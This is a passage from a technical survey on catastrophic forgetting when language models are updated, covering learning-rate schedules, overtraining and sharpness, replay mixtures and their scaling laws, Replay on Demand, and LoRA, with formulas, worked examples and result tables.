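S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps of the update, and B, E and β are fitted constants. B is positive for old text, whose loss rises, and negative for new text. The second term grows quickly at first and then levels off, and a higher learning rate makes it grow sooner. The first term falls with more training, and further as the learning rate decays.

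The formula also explains the warm-up result. According to *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024), the warm-up is a small part of the run, so lengthening it hardly changes the sum of the learning rates or the amount of decay.

Longer continued pretraining can reduce forgetting if the base model has had little pretraining or the new text is close to the old. In these cases, the loss on old text can rise and then fall below its starting value. According to Wang, Tissue and colleagues, this fall is unlikely when the base model is well trained and the distribution shift is large, however long the update runs.

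A very low learning rate requires more compute. Marek and colleagues started with models that had 6 million weights and the same loss on English, then trained them on Spanish at different rates until they all reached the same Spanish loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

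The best peak learning rate also depends on the data. In the experiment with monthly web pages described earlier, where each month resembled the last, a thirtieth of the original peak worked best. Researchers often find a suitable value by trial and error. Thede and colleagues compared several rates in small pilot runs, tuned the rate again for the full batch size, and chose a peak of 0.00012.

### Schedules that never fully decay

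Re-warming is necessary only because the learning rate has already decayed. Schedules without a fixed end, often called infinite schedules, avoid the need for it. The rate rises to its peak once, falls to an intermediate value and stays there while new text arrives. When the developer wants a finished model, a short final decay lowers the loss. The developer also keeps the checkpoint from just before that decay and starts the next update from it at the intermediate rate.

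Ibrahim and colleagues found that such schedules reached about the same loss as a cosine schedule on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama. The schedules also matched repeated re-warming on three successive portions of SlimPajama, with negligible forgetting between portions. These tests involved no distribution shift. DeepSeek used the idea on a much larger scale, taking a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 whose learning rate had not been decayed and training it on 6 trillion more tokens, 30 percent of them old data. The model became much better at code and kept most of its ability in natural language.

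*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) describes an experiment with large shifts in training data. A model with 570 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens of English web text and then on 100 billion tokens of code. The table gives its average score on seven English tests after training on the code.

| Learning rate during the code stage | No old text | Half old text |
|---|---|---|
| Re-warmed to 0.0003, then decayed | 38.6 | 46.4 |
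| Constant at 0.0001, then decayed | 40.1 | 46.4 |
| Constant at 0.0002, then decayed | 39.3 | 46.8 |

Without old text, the infinite schedules preserved up to 1.5 points more than re-warming did. When half the training text was old, they added at most 0.4 points, while the old text itself added 6 to 8. In the runs without old text, the infinite-schedule model that forgot least also learned code slightly less well. Some of its advantage may have come from a lower learning rate, since the re-warmed model's rate rose to 0.0003.

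Checkpoints saved before the learning rate decays are also better at learning a new domain. Wang, Tissue and colleagues compared base models whose learning rates had decayed by different amounts. Models with less decay reached a lower loss on the new text, with or without re-warming. They recommend that developers of open models also release a version with less decay.

### When longer pretraining makes a model worse

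Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that extra pretraining can improve a base model but make it worse after finetuning. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They took published checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and finetuned each on instruction data with the learning rate that worked best on the new task.

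Before finetuning, the model kept improving as pretraining continued to 3 trillion tokens. But after finetuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. This put it level with a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. When the researchers instead taught the model to handle images, longer pretraining still improved the new skill but caused larger losses on some older ones.

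The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the effect might still appear with more training.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had both more training and a lower rate. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on pretraining text. Finetuning at a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than this sensitivity grows, but eventually the sensitivity grows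 faster, and further pretraining makes the model worse after noise or finetuning.

A lower finetuning learning rate can compensate for longer pretraining, but the model may then learn too little from finetuning. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened performance on old text for four of six datasets. For two of the six, it also worsened performance on the new task.

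They explain the growing sensitivity with a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the loss by σ², but noise in the weights can then disturb that feature too. If the noise has variance γ² and the network has width d, learning the feature changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

2dγ²σ − σ²

This is positive once σ falls below 2dγ². Later features are weaker, so the network eventually learns features whose harm under noise outweighs their benefit. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for finetuning when the new task differs enough from the old one.

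*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides evidence that longer pretraining can make finetuning less stable in OLMo models, though it made finetuning more stable in small vision models.

### Learning rate and sharpness

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for the cause of this sensitivity. They first compared learning rates for instruction finetuning on four models with a billion weights each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. Every model lost some general ability. At the same training loss on the new data, models finetuned at higher learning rates did worse on six general tests.

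They also measured how far the hidden states had drifted from those of the base model. For each version, they found the main directions in which its hidden states varied across a set of texts, then averaged the angles between these directions and the base model's. An angle of zero means that the main directions are unchanged. At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles.

Longer training steps cause more drift in the representations for the same reduction in loss. The drift grows roughly in proportion to the step's length, but each increase in length lowers the loss by less than the one before. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.10 and turns the representations by 1 degree, while a step twice as long lowers it by 0.15 and turns them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes either three short steps, which cause 3 degrees of drift, or two long steps,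 which cause 4 degrees.

Rofin and colleagues link this to sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Take a loss ½sx² that depends on a single weight x, with curvature s. One step of gradient descent gives

x′ = x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If the learning rate η times the curvature s is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than it began. Training can therefore be stable only where the curvature is at most 2/η. Lowering the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this limit from 200 to 2,000. In ordinary gradient descent, the curvature tends to rise until it reaches the limit, so a lower rate allows it to rise further. Language models train on random batches with optimizers that rescale the steps, so this exact limit may not apply to them.

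Measuring sharpness directly takes too much computation for large models, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it from how much small random changes to the weights altered the predictions. They had checked this method on a model with 14 million weights. In five language models, the estimate rose as the learning rate fell. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, it stayed flat during a long phase at a constant learning rate, then rose steeply when the rate began to decay. In SmolLM3, the forgetting caused by later finetuning jumped at the same point.

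This timing suggests that decay matters more than the number of tokens, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove causation. Developers often change the training data when they start the decay. Decay to a low rate also cannot be the whole explanation, because all of Springer's small models ended at a rate of zero and the longer-trained ones were still more sensitive. Longer runs spend more steps at low rates, so the models' sharpness may have had more time to grow, but this is only a guess.

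### Training models to forget less later

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion weights with and without learning rate decay, then finetuned each model at its best learning rate. The table compares the models trained without decay with the best result from any schedule that included it. Lower loss and higher scores are better.

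| Model | Loss before finetuning | Test score before finetuning | Test score after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |

The models trained without learning rate decay were worse before finetuning but slightly better afterwards, and they had lower sharpness. This is evidence that decay plays a causal role, although the gains are small. The scores after finetuning measure instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness, so they do not measure forgetting alone.

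Watts and colleagues tried three ways to reduce sharpness. Two were simple changes to the pretraining schedule: a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay. Both reduced later forgetting, even when they made the base model worse. In models with 60 million weights, decaying the learning rate over the last 20 percent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying it over the last 5 percent gave the best balance between learning and forgetting.

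The third method was sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, which looks for weights whose neighbors also have low loss:

minimize over θ the largest value of L(θ + ε) for changes ε no longer than ρ

Each training step first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes a second gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Computing two gradients per step roughly doubles the compute. After pretraining on 192 billion tokens this way, the 60-million-weight model forgot about 0.1 nats when finetuned on code, compared with 0.5 for a normally trained model that reached the same loss on code. The first model's loss also had lower curvature in the direction of finetuning.

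Using SAM only during the final decay gave much of this benefit and took about 10 percent more compute. Watts and colleagues also applied SAM to OLMo 2 1B during 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The base model scored 42.9 on general tests, against 43.2 with ordinary mid-training. It forgot 22 to 35 percent less after finetuning on two mathematics sets and one instruction set, but not after finetuning on music, and Watts and colleagues don't know why.

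### Full models or sharp ones?

Limited capacity and growing sharpness both predict that a longer-trained model will forget more. Sharpness also explains why the same model forgets different amounts at different learning rates while learning the new data equally well, and why SmolLM3's forgetting jumped at the start of the learning-rate decay instead of growing steadily. Watts and colleagues found that among models of equal size and pretraining loss, those trained with SAM forgot less, which a lack of capacity cannot easily explain. Marek and colleagues, who proposed the capacity account, likewise found that among models of the same size and loss, those pretrained at a higher learning rate forgot less.

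Marek's small models could not do well in both English and Spanish, even when they trained on both from the start. Their limited capacity explains this, but sharpness cannot, because the models had no earlier knowledge to overwrite.

The two causes, limited capacity and sharpness, may overlap. A model that stores more information in each weight could also be more sensitive to noise, so the noise tests of Springer and Rofin do not fully separate them. For models with plenty of spare capacity, sharpness is the more likely reason that updates after longer training carry a greater risk of forgetting.

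### Does this apply to continued pretraining?

Most of the evidence on overtraining and sharpness comes from supervised finetuning, which uses far less text than continued pretraining. Watts and colleagues finetuned on at most 10 million tokens, while continued pretraining can use hundreds of billions. Larger updates also move the weights too far for curvature at the starting point to predict forgetting well.

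The best evidence that the results carry over to training on raw text comes from Marek's Spanish experiments. A high learning rate in pretraining and a low one afterwards also reduced forgetting in those experiments, with and without replay, but the models had only 6 million weights.

The length of pretraining may affect forgetting less if the learning rate has not decayed. Wang, Tissue and colleagues kept the learning rate constant throughout and started continued pretraining from different checkpoints. Training on the new text had nearly the same effect on the loss on the old text from every checkpoint. This fits Rofin's finding that sharpness stayed about the same at a constant learning rate.

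Re-warming, which raises the learning rate again after it has decayed, further complicates the comparison. If the model starts in a region of the loss surface that is too sharply curved for the higher rate, the first large steps will push it out. This could explain why re-warming raised the loss even when Ibrahim and colleagues continued training on the same text. The initial sharpness might matter little after many steps at the higher rate, but this is a conjecture.

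Someone who has only a checkpoint whose learning rate has already decayed can still introduce the new data gradually. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that OLMo-1B suffered less from overtraining when the training objective shifted gradually from the old text to the new instructions. Mixing in a constant share of old examples throughout finetuning also helped.

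## How much old data must be mixed in to prevent forgetting?

Replay prevents much of the forgetting even when old text makes up a very small share of the training data. To prevent nearly all forgetting, that share may need to be from 1 percent to about 70 percent, depending mainly on how much new text there is and how different it is from the old text.

### From English to German

In the runs described in the previous section, Ibrahim and colleagues took a model with 405 million weights, trained on the mostly English Pile, and trained it further on German web pages. They varied the share of old text mixed in, re-warming the learning rate to its earlier peak each time. Every run used 200 billion tokens in total, so old text replaced new text. At 25 percent replay, the model trained on 150 billion tokens of German and 50 billion from the Pile.

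| Share of old text | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.17 | – | – |
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 1 percent | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| 5 percent | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| 10 percent | 2.46 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 25 percent | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 50 percent | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Retrained from scratch on everything | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

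Without replay, the model's loss on English rose by 1.39 nats. Mixing in 1 percent old text removed about half of that increase and raised the loss on German by only 0.01. With 25 percent, 0.16 nats of forgetting remained, and the loss on German was 0.05 higher than without replay. Going from 25 to 50 percent reduced forgetting by another 0.09 nats but raised the loss on German by a further 0.06.

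Retraining used 500 billion tokens, two and a half times as many as the update. With 25 percent replay, the updated model had the same average loss as the retrained model, though it was slightly better at German and slightly worse at English. The two also scored about the same on a set of English tests, averaging 32.5 percent for the updated model and 32.4 for the retrained one. The model averaged 34.0 percent before the update and 29.2 after training on German alone.

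A milder shift needs much less old text. When the same model moved from the Pile to SlimPajama, the newer English collection, its loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 nats without replay, 0.09 with 1 percent replay and 0.06 with 5 percent. With German, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.07 nats even when half the training text was old. For a model with 10 billion weights trained on SlimPajama, 5 percent replay cut the rise from 0.23 to 0.04 nats and did not measurably affect the loss on new text. Its average loss was then within 0.02 nats of the retrained model's.

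Differences in the effects of replay shares show up very early in training, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing several shares in short trial runs before the full update.

### A formula for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, looked for a formula that predicts forgetting in advance. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on web text. They then trained them further on 12 kinds of text, including emails, court opinions and code from GitHub. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of old text from zero to 5 percent, for a total of 1,500 runs. The formula they fitted is

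L_after = L_before + A D^β / ((1 + B p) N)^α + E

L_before and L_after are the losses on old text before and after the update. The rest of the right-hand side is the forgetting:

- D is the number of distinct new tokens. A larger set takes longer to learn, and the weights move further in that time. The exponent β is between 0.10 and 0.48, so doubling the new text raises this part of the forgetting by 40 percent at most.
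- N is the number of weights. Because α is positive, larger models forget less.
- p is the share of old text in the training mixture, and B measures how much it helps. Replay has the same effect in the formula as multiplying the size of the model by 1 + Bp. B ranges from 263 for court opinions to 9,135 for mathematics problems, which are very unlike the web text.
- A sets the overall scale for each kind of text.
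- E is about 0.05 nats and remains even if all the text is old. Bethune and colleagues trained at a constant learning rate above the final rate of pretraining, which undoes some of the benefit of the earlier decay.

For GitHub code, the fitted constants are A = 85, B = 1,512, E = 0.05, α = 0.61 and β = 0.33. A model with 334 million weights that trains on 30 million tokens of code without replay should forget

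85 × 30,000,000^0.33 / 334,000,000^0.61 + 0.05 = 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.21 nats

With 1 percent old text, 1 + Bp is 16.12, so the model should forget about as little as one 16 times its size. Raising 16.12 to the power 0.61 gives 5.45, and dividing 0.16 by this gives 0.03. Adding the constant E brings the total predicted forgetting to 0.08 nats, most of which is E. Using 5 percent old text would lower the total only to 0.06.

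The predictions were off by an average of 0.5 percent of the total loss. On a loss of 3 nats, that is 0.015, which is small compared with 0.21 but not with 0.03. The formula also extrapolated fairly well. When fitted only on models with up to 334 million weights and up to 3 million new tokens, it predicted the results for larger models and larger sets to within 0.8 percent.

Such updates need little old text. In one typical run with 1 percent replay, the model had trained on only about 600,000 old tokens when its loss on unseen new text was lowest. But the old text must be varied enough. When Bethune and colleagues gave a small model only a few distinct old tokens during a long run, the model trained on them repeatedly, overfitted to them and forgot more of everything else.

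### Why 1 percent is enough in one case and 25 in another

These runs are the source of a popular rule of thumb that 1 percent of old text prevents forgetting. The German results seem to contradict it, since 1 percent left the model 0.66 nats worse, but the updates were very different. The German run used 200 billion tokens, nearly 7,000 times as many as the largest set in the 1,500 runs. It also returned to the full peak learning rate and ran to its planned end, whereas Bethune and colleagues used a thirtieth of the peak and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen new text. German also differs more from the Pile than most of their subjects do from English web text.

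The formula predicts more forgetting as the amount of new text grows. At 200 billion tokens of code, far beyond the range it was tested on, its main term would be 18 times as large as at 30 million. One percent old data is therefore a reasonable starting point for a brief update on a few million tokens at a low learning rate, but too little for a long update in a new language.

### Choosing a mixture from small runs

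A developer planning a large update can't realistically try every mixture at full size. Two groups have proposed formulas for predicting the best mixture from smaller experiments.

*CMR Scaling Law* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines the critical mixture ratio as the largest share of new domain text that meets two conditions. The loss on general text must end no higher than it began, apart from a small tolerance. It must also have started to fall before training ends, since it typically rises at the start of an update and falls later. The model loses general ability if the share is above this ratio, and learns less of the domain than it safely could if the share is below it.

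To estimate the ratio, they train with a few mixtures and fit a curve to each of the two losses:

L(R) = a R^s + b

R is the share of domain text, and a, s and b are fitted constants. The curves predicted the losses for untried mixtures to within 0.05 percent. A similar curve describes how the losses change as training continues. Together, the curves give the largest safe share of domain text for a planned number of tokens.

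Gu and colleagues pretrained models on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code, then trained them on 20 billion tokens of mixed general and financial text. The critical ratio, the largest share of new text the mixture could contain without causing forgetting, was 29.8 percent for a model with 460 million weights and 34.9 percent for a model with 940 million. For scientific papers, which were more common than financial text in the original training data, the smaller model's ratio was 36.7 percent. Between 63 and 70 percent of the mixture therefore had to be old text.

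That is far more than the 25 percent that was enough in German, largely because the two groups set different targets. Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to match the average loss of a retrained model, and accepted somewhat worse English in return for better German. Gu and colleagues allow almost no lasting loss. None of the German runs would have met that standard without a generous tolerance.

Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, include the size of the model in the formula:

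L = E + A/N^α + B r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and r is the share of the mixture made up of the kind of text whose loss is being predicted. A developer fits the formula twice, once for general text and once for domain text. E is a floor that the loss approaches. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks with more training, by an amount that depends on the mixture. The last term becomes large when there is very little text of the relevant kind, and the small constant ε keeps it finite when there is none.

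They fitted the formula to Qwen 1.5 models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, using nine mixtures for each of six domains, including law, medicine and music. The formula explained more than 97 percent of the variation in loss. It also correctly predicted the general loss of a 7-billion-weight model that was not used in the fitting. To choose a mixture, a developer sets a limit on general loss, then uses the largest share of domain data for which the formula predicts a loss below that limit.

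Fitting the formula for each new domain still takes a lot of compute. Que and colleagues add a term F/K^μ, where K measures how readily a model learns the domain. They can estimate K from a short trial, using the initial loss and how fast it falls. This reduces the training compute for a new domain to about 1 percent of the usual amount.

With positive constants and a fixed mixture, more training never raises the loss predicted by the formula. But in Gu's experiments, general loss rose at first, and it stayed up when the mixture had too little old text. The formula may therefore be too optimistic about forgetting in short updates and in mixtures with little replay. Both laws also depend on the base model, so the constants for one model family can't simply be used for another.

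Replaying old text also uses computation that could go to new text or a larger model. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) compared these uses in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, with Llama-type models and 100 billion tokens in each of several languages. They found that replaying a small share of old text was a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but that enlarging the model was better than raising that share further.

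Abbes and colleagues combined replay with gradient alignment, which favors training steps on which the gradients for different examples agree, so that learning new text is less likely to harm performance on old text. Both replay and alignment made learning more stable, and the team's version of the combination, called meta-experience replay, needed almost no extra computation or memory. They were the first to show that alignment works in the pretraining of large language models.

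### Replay can also improve the new task

Replay slightly reduced what the model learned in the German runs, but it can increase learning when there is little new text. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) pretrained models with 150 million weights on general web text and then trained them on just 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They first tuned the learning rate and number of passes for ordinary finetuning to get a strong baseline. They then mixed in web text and shortened pretraining by the same amount, keeping the total at 4 billion tokens.

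Replay lowered the loss on unseen text from all three target sets. Kotha and Liang calculate that ordinary finetuning would have needed 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. (A figure caption in the paper gives 1.87 for mathematics.) Code tolerated the least replay, perhaps because the web text had been filtered to exclude code.

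Replay helped most when the target text was new to the model. When three-quarters of the code had already appeared during pretraining, replaying web text later made no difference or was slightly harmful.

They also tested larger models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to navigate websites from a limited number of human demonstrations, and reached 32.9 percent accuracy without replay. Mixing in general instruction data improved this by up to 4.5 percent, more than mixing in demonstrations from another web navigation task. They trained the base version on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replaying English text improved its answers to Basque questions by up to 2 percent. Llama's training data are not public, so both tests replayed similar public text.

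Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replaying old text can help a model learn the new text. Training is briefly unstable when it switches to the new text, and replay dampens this a little. More importantly, a model that reads a small dataset many times can overfit a few unusual examples. Mixing in general text makes this less likely. Bethune and colleagues also found that replay helped models trained on 900,000 tokens of email. The models' loss on unseen emails was lowest with a small amount of old text and rose again with larger amounts.

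The German runs gained nothing from old text because they had little risk of overfitting. With 200 billion tokens, the model never read the same German page repeatedly, so old text only replaced useful new text. A developer with little new text would normally keep all of it and add old text to it. The run then takes 1/(1 − p) times as many steps, where p is the share of old text. If half the text is old, the run takes twice as long, which is practical when the new set is small.

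### When the old data is unavailable

Most developers of open models don't release their training data. Someone who updates such a model can replay similar public text, or let the model write the text itself. Marek and colleagues tested both, with the objective

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new text. L_replay is an error measured on replay text, and λ sets how much it counts. They compared two versions of L_replay. One is the ordinary next-token loss, as if the replay text were more training data. The other measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a frozen copy of the base model. At each position it equals

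Σ p₀(t) ln (p₀(t) / p(t))

where p₀(t) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to token t, p(t) is the probability that the updated model gives it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, is zero when the two models make the same predictions and positive otherwise.

A small example shows why the choice matters. Suppose that after a certain phrase the base model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. For next-token training, the gradient for the score of "cat" is its probability minus one when "cat" comes next, or −0.3, and simply its probability when "dog" comes next, or 0.7. In text that the model itself wrote, "cat" follows 70 percent of the time, and the average gradient is

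0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

On average, nothing changes, which is what replay should achieve at the start of an update. But each example still pushes the score up or down, so small batches add noise. If "cat" follows only half the time in substitute text from another source, the average gradient becomes 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.2, and training lowers the score of "cat". The model then learns the patterns of the substitute text as well as the new task. Matching the original model's full predictions avoids both problems, because the gradient for "cat" is then p(t) − p₀(t), which is zero at the start whatever the text contains.

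Marek and colleagues generated replay text from a post-trained model by prompting it with only the marker that opens every document. The chat model Llama 3.2 1B Instruct then produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program. This method does not require writing a representative set of questions for the model.

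They then used that model for the experiment mentioned earlier on Verilog, the hardware language, with about 200,000 training examples. Ordinary finetuning made the model better at Verilog and worse at the three general tests. Training it to match the base model's predictions as well removed almost all of this forgetting, and worked equally well on the model's own text and on public pretraining data from Olmo 3. Replaying the Olmo 3 data with next-token training caused more forgetting than using no replay.

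In a smaller test, a model with 205 million weights learned mathematics from 10 million tokens. Next-token training on replay text worked almost as well as matching predictions, and text generated by the model was again as good as the real pretraining data. The real data was available for this model, so the old and replayed text came from the same source, unlike in the test with Olmo 3.

Replay also makes a high learning rate safer. When each batch included old text, the small models that learned Spanish could train at a high rate and reach the same Spanish loss much sooner, while forgetting little.

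Matching predictions takes extra computation, mainly because the frozen copy must also process the replay text. In most of these experiments, the replay batch was a quarter the size of the main one, which limits the extra computation. A more serious concern is that the results may not carry over to large models. Only the Verilog test used a model with a billion weights, and replay can't prevent forgetting in a model with no spare capacity. Text generated freely by a model may also omit knowledge that rarely appears in its output, and three general tests would not reveal the loss of that knowledge.

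### Replay on demand

A fixed mixture spends the same effort on old material throughout training, whether or not the model is forgetting it. In Replay on Demand, Thede and colleagues let the model's current losses determine how much old text to use and which. The method gives every candidate passage a score:

score of a new passage = current loss − loss of a specialist model

score of an old passage = current loss − loss of the base model

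The specialist is a copy of the base model trained on the new text alone, with no protection against forgetting. Its loss on a passage indicates how well a model can learn to predict that passage, so a new passage's score measures how much the current model still has to learn from it. An old passage's score measures how much of it the model has forgotten so far. Both scores are in nats, and at each step the method trains on the highest-scoring candidates.

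Suppose a batch holds four passages and there are eight candidates. The numbers here are invented:

| Candidate | Current loss | Reference loss | Score | In the batch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New: appeal ruling | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.50 | yes |
| Old: French web page | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.30 | yes |
| New: tax regulation | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.20 | yes |
| Old: encyclopedia article | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.12 | yes |
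| New: list of case numbers | 1.40 | 1.32 | 0.08 | no |
| Old: Python program | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | no |
| New: standard contract | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | no |
| Old: mathematics textbook | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | no |

Half of this batch is old text, although nobody set that share. The list of case numbers has a higher loss than the tax regulation, but even the specialist model predicts it badly, so training on it would gain little. At the first step of an update, the current model is the base model, so all old passages score zero and the batch is almost entirely new text. As the model learns the new text and forgets some of the old, the share of old text rises.

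In the experiments, each batch held 1,024 passages chosen from about twice as many. The table gives the results for Nemotron 12B, an Nvidia model, after 12.4 billion tokens of training on legal text. The old text came from the model's pretraining data. The last column is the average drop on four groups of tests, in percentage points.

| Method | Share of old text | Loss on legal text | Forgetting in nats | Drop in test scores |
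|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0 | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Fixed share | 10 percent | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Fixed share | 20 percent | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Fixed share | 50 percent | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Replay on Demand | 21 percent | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |

Thede and colleagues emphasize the comparison with 10 percent replay, where their method reduced forgetting by 43 percent, from 0.125 to 0.071 nats, at the same loss on legal text. But their method used twice as much old text as that baseline. Compared with a fixed share of 20 percent, it reduced forgetting by only 13 percent, with a slightly lower loss on legal text. They ran each experiment once, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

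The method did better when Nemotron learned German. Nemotron forgot about as much as with a fixed 32 percent share of old text (0.073 against 0.077 nats), but its loss on German was clearly lower (1.788 against 1.813). The method chose the sources that a model without replay forgot most at up to 2.1 times their share of the old data, and chose well-remembered sources such as mathematics textbooks less often. The results were worse when the researchers used the same scores but fixed the overall share of old text. Much of the benefit therefore comes from letting old and new passages compete for selection.

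Replay on Demand's advantage shrank when Thede and colleagues used substitute data. They replayed Nvidia's data because the training data of Qwen3.5 are not public. When the 9-billion-weight Qwen model learned German, Replay on Demand gave slightly less forgetting in nats than a fixed share of 17 percent, but a larger drop in test scores (6.1 points against 5.2). Most of the gap was in reasoning. One likely reason is that a model trained to predict the next token can lower its loss on substitute text by learning the text's style without recovering what it knew before. Thede and colleagues note that comparing the model's full predictions with the base model's would avoid this, but they did not test it.

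The method also takes much more computation than its token count suggests. A developer must first train the specialist, which took as many tokens as the main run. During the main run, the model has to score two passages for every one it trains on. By the usual estimate, scoring a passage takes a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring adds about two-thirds to the computation of the main run. Including the specialist's training, the method takes about 2.7 times as much computation as one run with a fixed share. With nearly the same amount of computation, a developer could try three fixed shares and keep the best.

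Smaller models can do most of this extra work. A specialist with 4 billion weights worked as well for a 9-billion-weight model as a full-sized specialist did. Thede and colleagues also recorded the batches chosen for the 4-billion-weight Qwen model and trained a 35-billion-weight model on them in the same order. The larger model forgot 0.024 nats, compared with 0.027 for a fixed 32 percent share of old data, and its loss on German was practically the same. Replay on Demand removed the need to choose a share at that size, but it did hardly better than a well-chosen fixed mixture.

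## Do parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA forget less?

Replay and a low learning rate limit forgetting but still let every weight change. Parameter-efficient methods instead freeze the original weights and train a small number of new ones. Many developers regard the best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), as protection against forgetting. At the usual settings, models trained with LoRA forget less than fully finetuned models, but they often learn less too. When models that have learned the same amount are compared, LoRA's advantage shrinks in continued pretraining on code, and in mathematics full finetuning often forgets less.

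### How LoRA works

A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Full finetuning can change every number in W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The constant α scales the correction. The developer chooses the rank r, usually between 8 and 64, which is far smaller than d or k. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives a matrix with the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Every row is a multiple of the same row, so the correction can respond to only one pattern in the input, while a rank of 16 allows 16 patterns.

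A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, LoRA's matrices B and A together have 4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or 0.78 percent as many. At rank 256 they have 2.1 million, or 12.5 percent.

Either B or A starts at zero, so the correction is zero at first and training begins from an exact copy of the base model. The developer can store the two small matrices separately from the base model as an adapter and remove it later. LoRA also saves memory, because the optimizer keeps running averages only for the weights it trains. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a low-rank LoRA training step takes slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of a full finetuning step.

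Standard LoRA freezes the input and output embeddings, so the output embeddings of unused tokens cannot drift. Han and colleagues blamed that drift for much of the forgetting. In one test, training the output layer alongside LoRA raised forgetting 23-fold.

Other parameter-efficient methods put the new weights elsewhere. Adapter layers are small networks inserted between the existing layers. Prompt tuning trains a short sequence of artificial token embeddings that precedes every input. LLaMA Pro, a 2024 method, adds whole transformer blocks that initially pass their input through unchanged, and trains only those blocks. These methods all leave the original weights intact, but the model can still forget because the new parts also affect its predictions on old text.

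### The study behind the common view

The comparison by Biderman, Portes and colleagues in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) is the usual reference for LoRA and forgetting. They continued pretraining the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. They measured learning with HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. The table gives the share of correct answers after 20 billion tokens.

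| Method | Code: HumanEval | Code: old skills | Mathematics: GSM8K | Mathematics: old skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.162 | 0.635 | 0.158 | 0.637 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.196 | 0.626 | 0.163 | 0.627 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.224 | 0.617 | 0.202 | 0.616 |
| Full finetuning | 0.263 | 0.545 | 0.293 | 0.618 |

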